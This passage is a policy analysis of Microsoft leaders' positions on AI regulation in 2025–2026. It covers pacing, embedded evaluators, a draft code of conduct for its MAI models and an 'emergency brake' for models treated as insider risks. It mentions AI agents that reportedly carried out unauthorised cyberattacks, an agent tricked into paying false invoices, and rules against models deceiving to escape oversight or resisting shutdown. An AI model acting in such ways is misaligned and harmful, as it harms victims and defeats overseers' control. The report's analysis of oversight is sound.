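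Smith told Reuters on 18 July that Microsoft would probably sign but had to read the documents first, according to The Star's *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). Meta refused to sign. On 31 July Nanna-Louise Linde, who runs Microsoft's government affairs in Europe, announced that the company would sign. Her reasons included trust in Microsoft's models and its record of complying with EU law, and she added that the AI Act "would benefit from simplification", CIO Dive (2025) reported. The Commission lists Microsoft as a signatory of the whole code, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Microsoft thus accepted binding duties to document its most advanced models and manage their risks, but developers do not need a licence before releasing a model.

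### Social permission

By 2026 Nadella was talking less about what governments should require and more about whether the public would tolerate AI. At Davos on 20 January, he told Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, that AI had to improve health, education, public services and the competitiveness of businesses large and small. Otherwise, he said, "we will quickly lose even the social permission" to spend scarce energy on generating tokens, the pieces of text that AI models produce (transcript in Digital Watch, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, 2026).

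Nadella wanted AI to spread widely and quickly. He said it would be a sign of a bubble if only technology companies benefited (The Irish Times, *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns*, 2026). He wanted mostly practical help from governments: policies that attract investment, and modern electricity grids, which private money could not provide alone. He praised Europe's lead in privacy and AI safety, but told Europeans that protecting their own market would not make them competitive.

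He also warned that a company is "leaking enterprise value to some model company somewhere" if it cannot put its own know-how into a model it controls.

That concern became the main theme of an interview with The Wall Street Journal in June 2026. Revell (2026) covered it on 22 June in *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race*, and The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build* quotes it at greater length. Nadella said AI companies could not tell people that all white-collar jobs were gone and AI might even be a weapon, then add that "we will use all the power to build data centres". He said that if a few models took all the value, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it". He compared the likely backlash to the anger at globalisation in communities that had lost out. He said the industry now had to do "the hard work in earning the social permission".

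The Next Web read this as an attack on OpenAI and Anthropic. That is plausible, since they are the leading sellers of closed frontier models, but Nadella names neither company in the remarks it quotes. The article also took "power" to mean freedom to build, but he more likely meant electricity, given what he said in January.

Nadella proposed a commercial remedy, saying companies should use a range of models at different prices and improve them with their own data on systems they control. Microsoft sells such systems. It had just released a set of cheaper models and was considering whether to host one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Next Web pointed out that Microsoft is itself one of the largest concentrations of AI power, with a reported $190 billion to spend on datacentres and capacity that year, and that it gains if no single AI developer dominates. Microsoft's interest doesn't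 make his warning wrong, but the company would sell the most in the future he thinks the public will accept.

Social permission differs from a licence because it has no set conditions. A licensing law specifies who needs a licence, what they must do to get it, who decides, and what happens to those who go without. A company gets its licence by meeting those conditions, whether or not it is popular. Suppose residents turn against a planned datacentre because their electricity bills have risen, and the council rejects it. The developer has lost their permission, but nobody could have told it beforehand exactly what would have been enough to keep it, and another company may have caused the higher bills.

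Wide access also does not make AI safe. If Microsoft hosts a cheap, capable model, more businesses can use it and fewer depend on OpenAI or Anthropic, but more criminals can use it too. Licensing would put safety ahead of access by holding back a dangerous model until its developer had dealt with the danger. A government could also legislate for access, for instance through competition law, but Nadella did not ask for that in the remarks quoted from either occasion. When he said the political economy would not tolerate concentrated power, he was predicting a backlash, which might well produce new laws, and telling companies how to avoid that backlash.

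### Smith's complaint about rules

Smith returned to the subject of law that summer, after the US government twice intervened against frontier models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, citing a cybersecurity risk. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to delay the public release of its GPT-5.6 models and offer them first to partners the government had vetted. By 9 July Fable 5 was back on the market and OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 to the public.

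That day Fortune published Nolan's (2026) interview with Smith, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*. Smith said that nobody wanted to call for regulation, but that in practice the country already had "regulation without transparent or complete rules". Businesses could not plan without rules, he added.

He said the government had learned of an urgent risk and was right to intervene against Anthropic, but that export control was the only regulatory tool it could use. By his account, officials first asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market. When it refused, they restricted exports in a way that forced the company to withdraw the model at home as well as abroad. Legal experts doubted that the restrictions would have survived a court challenge, because export controls were not designed for a model that customers use over the internet.

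An executive order in June had set up a voluntary review of new models before release and explicitly avoided a licensing system. Critics told Fortune that the result looked like licensing anyway, without a law behind it. The government had not published its criteria for trusted partners or said which models it would vet next. Under Microsoft's 2023 plan, a developer would at least have known what tests it had to pass and, from a published threshold, whether it needed a licence.

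Smith again said that frontier models need assessment before release, which was closer to his 2023 position than to his answer to Cruz. But he did not say who should assess them or whether developers would have to wait for approval. He wanted a government that was not "heavy-handed" but had "enough of a touch that you can do what needs to be done". That could mean a light licensing system, or compulsory tests with a power to recall dangerous models.

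He also had foreign customers in mind. European politicians had taken the withdrawal of Anthropic's models as proof that they relied too much on American technology, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew a similar lesson. Smith thought they had misread the withdrawal, which he saw as an attempt to take the model away from everyone, including Americans. But he accepted that people abroad would not buy Microsoft's services unless they were confident that the supply would continue, and said that Washington and the American companies had to give them that assurance.

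## Pacing, outside evaluators and an emergency brake, September to December 2026

### Nadella's reply to Dario Amodei

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that AI capabilities were growing too fast for safety work to keep up and that this growth had to slow. His concerns included recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, and an incident in which AI agents reportedly carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. He also said Anthropic would let outsiders monitor its models' progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to outside monitoring and supported slowing deployment where safety required it. Elon Musk and Google's Demis Hassabis also backed a slower pace, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026).

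Nadella replied on X on Sunday 13 September, in a post that Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* quotes at length. He wrote that if AI is "not helping humanity and under human control, it's not worth pursuing". He said Microsoft "welcomes" research of this kind and the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right as the design goal". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He also welcomed "embedded evaluators", independent testers with continuing access inside an AI company, and he wanted working mechanisms, not "just talk".

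He added that "this cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and needed "broad representation across the ecosystem, countries, and fields, including academia". Free Press Journal takes "this" to mean the governance of frontier AI, which is the most likely reading. The demand is reasonable, because a pace set by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among themselves would affect everyone else. It also suits Microsoft, which depends on other developers' models and would not want them to set the terms alone. But a few companies can agree on a slowdown much faster than a body of governments, academics and smaller companies can.

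Nadella also wanted both closed and open-source models to thrive and the benefits of AI to spread widely. These goals are harder to combine with pacing than he acknowledged in the passages quoted, because a developer that has released a model for anyone to download cannot take it back if an evaluator later finds a danger.

The next evening Nadella posted a memo for employees on Microsoft's internal message board. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *微软CEO纳德拉发布警告* (2026), reported that he welcomed more outside testing and said people should take as much time as they needed as the risks grew. He warned that a company would otherwise lose its licence to operate anyway. He had used the same idea of public acceptance at Davos in 2024.

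In the memo, Nadella compared pacing to the research, development and testing that come before a product's release. Amodei wanted capabilities themselves to grow more slowly. Under Nadella's comparison, a developer could train a much stronger model as fast as it liked and use it internally, as long as it tested the model thoroughly before selling it. The difference matters most for recursive self-improvement, because a model can help build its successor before anyone outside the company has used it. Nadella supported taking time over safety, but he did not commit Microsoft to delaying a particular model in either the memo as reported or the quoted parts of the post, so it would go too far to say that he joined the call for a slowdown.

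Outside testing can also be more limited than embedded evaluation. A company can hire a tester for a week to examine a finished model, whereas an embedded evaluator could watch a model during training and see how the company responds to bad results. Nadella supported both, but in the reported remarks he did not say who would choose the evaluators, whether they could publish what they found, or whether they could stop a release.

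The rest of the memo was about Microsoft's business. Nadella repeated that customers should keep control of their own know-how, and he recommended Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building and running AI agents. He also said that people living near Microsoft's datacentres had to feel the benefits for the company to have permission to build more. He cited Quincy, Washington, as a community that had grown along with its datacentre.

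### The draft Code of Conduct

In his 13 September post, Nadella promised a code of conduct for MAI, Microsoft's own family of models. Microsoft AI, the division that builds them, published a draft the next day and opened it to comment in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads the division, described the code as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

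*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) summarises the main rules of the 37-page draft. Some are red lines that neither users nor the businesses running a model can override. Under these, a model must not assist cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, create malicious deepfakes, use deception to escape human oversight, or resist correction or shutdown by an authorised person. Under the other rules, a model must keep its reasoning visible and must not expand its own goals. Any AI systems it delegates work to must operate under limits at least as strict and obey instructions to shut down.

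The code was still a draft, and the public had six weeks to comment on it. Microsoft planned to use the revised version to guide model development from 2027. It had not trained its existing models on the draft, so the draft shows how Microsoft wants future models to behave but is not evidence of how current ones do.

Even a final version would be voluntary. Microsoft would write the rules, decide which comments to accept and judge whether its models complied. The consultation lets outsiders comment but gives them no decision-making power, much like Nadella's 2016 proposal to involve more people in the design of AI. The code also covers only MAI models, so it would not apply to the OpenAI models in Microsoft's products.

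### The missing science of alignment

In Seattle on 17 September, Nadella said that a "science of alignment" was still missing. In a post four days earlier, he had written that the purpose of deliberate pacing was to get alignment right. But if nobody can reliably measure whether a model is aligned, a developer cannot know when it has waited long enough, and an embedded evaluator has no agreed standard to apply. Evaluators could still test for narrower things, such as whether a model helps with a cyberattack or obeys an order to stop, but a model that passes may behave differently in untested situations.

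He also wanted norms for AI that begin with the United States and China. In 2024 he had called for global norms, and for norms shared by the United States and India. Starting with those two countries makes sense, since neither is likely to hold back its own developers while the other's carry on. But Nadella offered no plan for negotiating such norms or for checking that each country kept to them. Checking would be especially difficult without a science of alignment. The two governments might do better to start with something easier to observe, such as telling each other about serious incidents.

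### The October essay

Nadella set out a more detailed position on 10 October in an essay posted on his website and on X, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He put aside "the hard problem of alignment" and asked how organisations should govern models that they cannot fully understand. His answer was to treat every frontier model as an insider risk, the term security teams use for an employee whose access to important systems could lead to harm. A model can cause harm without being malicious because, like an employee, it can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control.

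Most of the essay is advice on designing secure systems, but four parts bear on policy.

Nadella wrote that organisations cannot outsource responsibility for what AI does on their behalf, and that "a model provider's assurances do not relieve us of that responsibility". On this view, if a bank's AI agent sends money to the wrong accounts, the bank cannot excuse itself by saying that the developer had promised the model was safe. Nadella did not say that the developer would owe nothing. A court or legislature would still have to divide the liability between them, and he gave no guidance on how. Microsoft would be on both sides of that question, since it develops models and deploys other companies' models.

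**The emergency brake.** Nadella wrote that an authorised person should always be able to "pause or shut down a model mid-task". He meant stopping a particular model while it works, though Deccan Chronicle's headline, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026), could suggest a brake on the development of AI as a whole. He did not specify who should authorise that person, or whether someone outside the organisation, such as a regulator, could ever order a stop.

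**Incident disclosure.** When a system fails or an attacker compromises it, Nadella wanted "timely disclosure to those affected". He also wanted ways to share what went wrong, which controls failed and how to prevent a repeat, so that the whole industry could learn. He set no deadline and did not mention reporting to a government. By comparison, the GDPR generally gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to a regulator.

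Nadella wanted the industry to set standards "where existing ones are insufficient" and to standardise the more advanced containment that stronger models will need. He did not say who should write these standards, though Smith had implied in his 2025 Senate testimony that companies would write most of them.

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and a fraudster tricks the agent into paying false invoices. Under Nadella's approach, an employee notices and stops the agent halfway through the day's payments. The retailer notifies the suppliers it has not yet paid, and later tells other companies which control failed. It cannot put all the blame on the model's developer.

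Nadella's essay includes no penalty for the retailer if it has no brake, or if it keeps the fraud quiet to protect its reputation. He named no regulator or law, so any penalty would have to come from an existing law, a contract or a lawsuit. A careless retailer could ignore his advice, much of which a careful one would probably have followed anyway.

### The two brakes and Smith's call for global regulation

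The emergency brake resembles the safety brake in the 2023 Blueprint. In October 2026, Smith separately called for global regulation and "real and effective safety standards". The last row of the table is an inference from what global regulation would involve.

| Proposal | Which systems it covers | Who must act | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety brake, 2023 | High-risk AI that controls critical infrastructure | Developers build the brake, operators test it, and datacentres provide a second way to intervene | Government, under a new law |
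| Emergency brake, October 2026 | Frontier models, closed or open-weight, that an organisation deploys | The organisation that deploys the model | Nobody outside the organisation, unless a law or contract adds a duty |
| Smith's call, October 2026 | AI in every country that joins | Governments first, then the companies they regulate | Governments, once the rules are law |

Nadella's emergency brake covers far more systems than the safety brake in Microsoft's 2023 plan, but it imposes a much weaker obligation. A law firm's AI research assistant would need an emergency brake if it ran on a frontier model, though it would never have needed a safety brake. For an electricity company, the 2023 plan would have been stricter in every respect.

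Putting the duty on deployers works better than licensing did for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A hospital that runs such a model on its own machines can install a brake and keep records of what the model does. But this works only for organisations that want to be careful, since a criminal who downloads the same model has no reason to restrain it.

An emergency brake also does little about the danger that Amodei described. It stops a model that is doing a task for someone, and a developer could use one in its own laboratory, but it does not slow the growth of capabilities or help anyone decide whether to train the next model. At Davos in 2024 Nadella wanted regulation in place before anyone used "lots of compute", but the October essay has no such requirement.

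Smith's appeal for global regulation could fill some of these gaps. Regulation would also bind companies that had ignored Nadella's advice, but governments must first agree on it, which may take years. A company can add an emergency brake on its own in the meantime. The two proposals are compatible, and governments could turn much of the essay into law by requiring a brake and setting a deadline for disclosure.

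### Objections to the essay

One objection is that Nadella gives the duties to customers while Microsoft sells them the tools. In his September memo, he promoted Foundry as a platform with security and guardrails built in. As in June, his advice not to depend on a single model also favours Microsoft, which offers many. Customers who follow the essay will need to buy or build a lot of software, and Microsoft would be an obvious supplier.

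Banks and hospitals still need to be able to stop an AI agent, whoever sells them the controls, so the objection does not make the advice bad. It is stronger against the essay's treatment of independence. Nadella insisted that no model should control the evidence used to check its own behaviour, and that organisations should decide for themselves what a model may do, but he did not apply the same test to the cloud provider. If Microsoft supplies the model, the controls and the activity records, a customer who has stopped trusting the model still has to trust Microsoft. An outside auditor with access to those records would help, as would a right to move the controls to another supplier.

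The blogger Nick Heer objected instead to the essay's vocabulary. In *Satya Nadella and Marc Benioff, Toadies*, Heer (2026) pointed out that the essay never uses the word "artificial" but uses "super intelligence" four times, counting the title. He accused Nadella of adopting the US administration's preferred term to please it, although no law required him to use it.

In his post of 13 September, Nadella wrote about "AI" and treated "superintelligence" as something that companies might pursue. Four weeks later he wrote of "today's Super Intelligence systems" and shortened the term to "SI". This change in wording is consistent with Heer's explanation but does not prove Nadella's motive.

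The new usage also makes promises about superintelligence ambiguous. The word has usually meant AI far more capable than humans. If it also means the agents that companies already use, a promise to keep superintelligence under control could refer to a future system or to current office software. A law that used the word would need to define it. Heer did not dispute the essay's advice on responsibility, brakes or disclosure.

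Constantin (2026) reported in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that Suleyman and Musk both responded to the essay on X. Her article accurately describes the seven principles as rules for companies that run AI models, not as a request for legislation.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with nine other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and six countries, including France and Canada. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

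Both promises are close to what Nadella had supported that autumn. The alerts would extend his idea of incident disclosure to governments, which he had left out of the essay. But "where appropriate" lets a company decide that a test is unnecessary, and the testing promise falls well short of giving embedded evaluators continuing access. The United States and China, where Nadella had wanted norms to begin, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

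Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026), quoting The Verge on 18 November, reports that Nadella called himself "AGI-pilled", slang for someone convinced that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, will transform the world. He was referring to the startling ways he thought AI might change the structure of the economy, and to the political changes that could follow.
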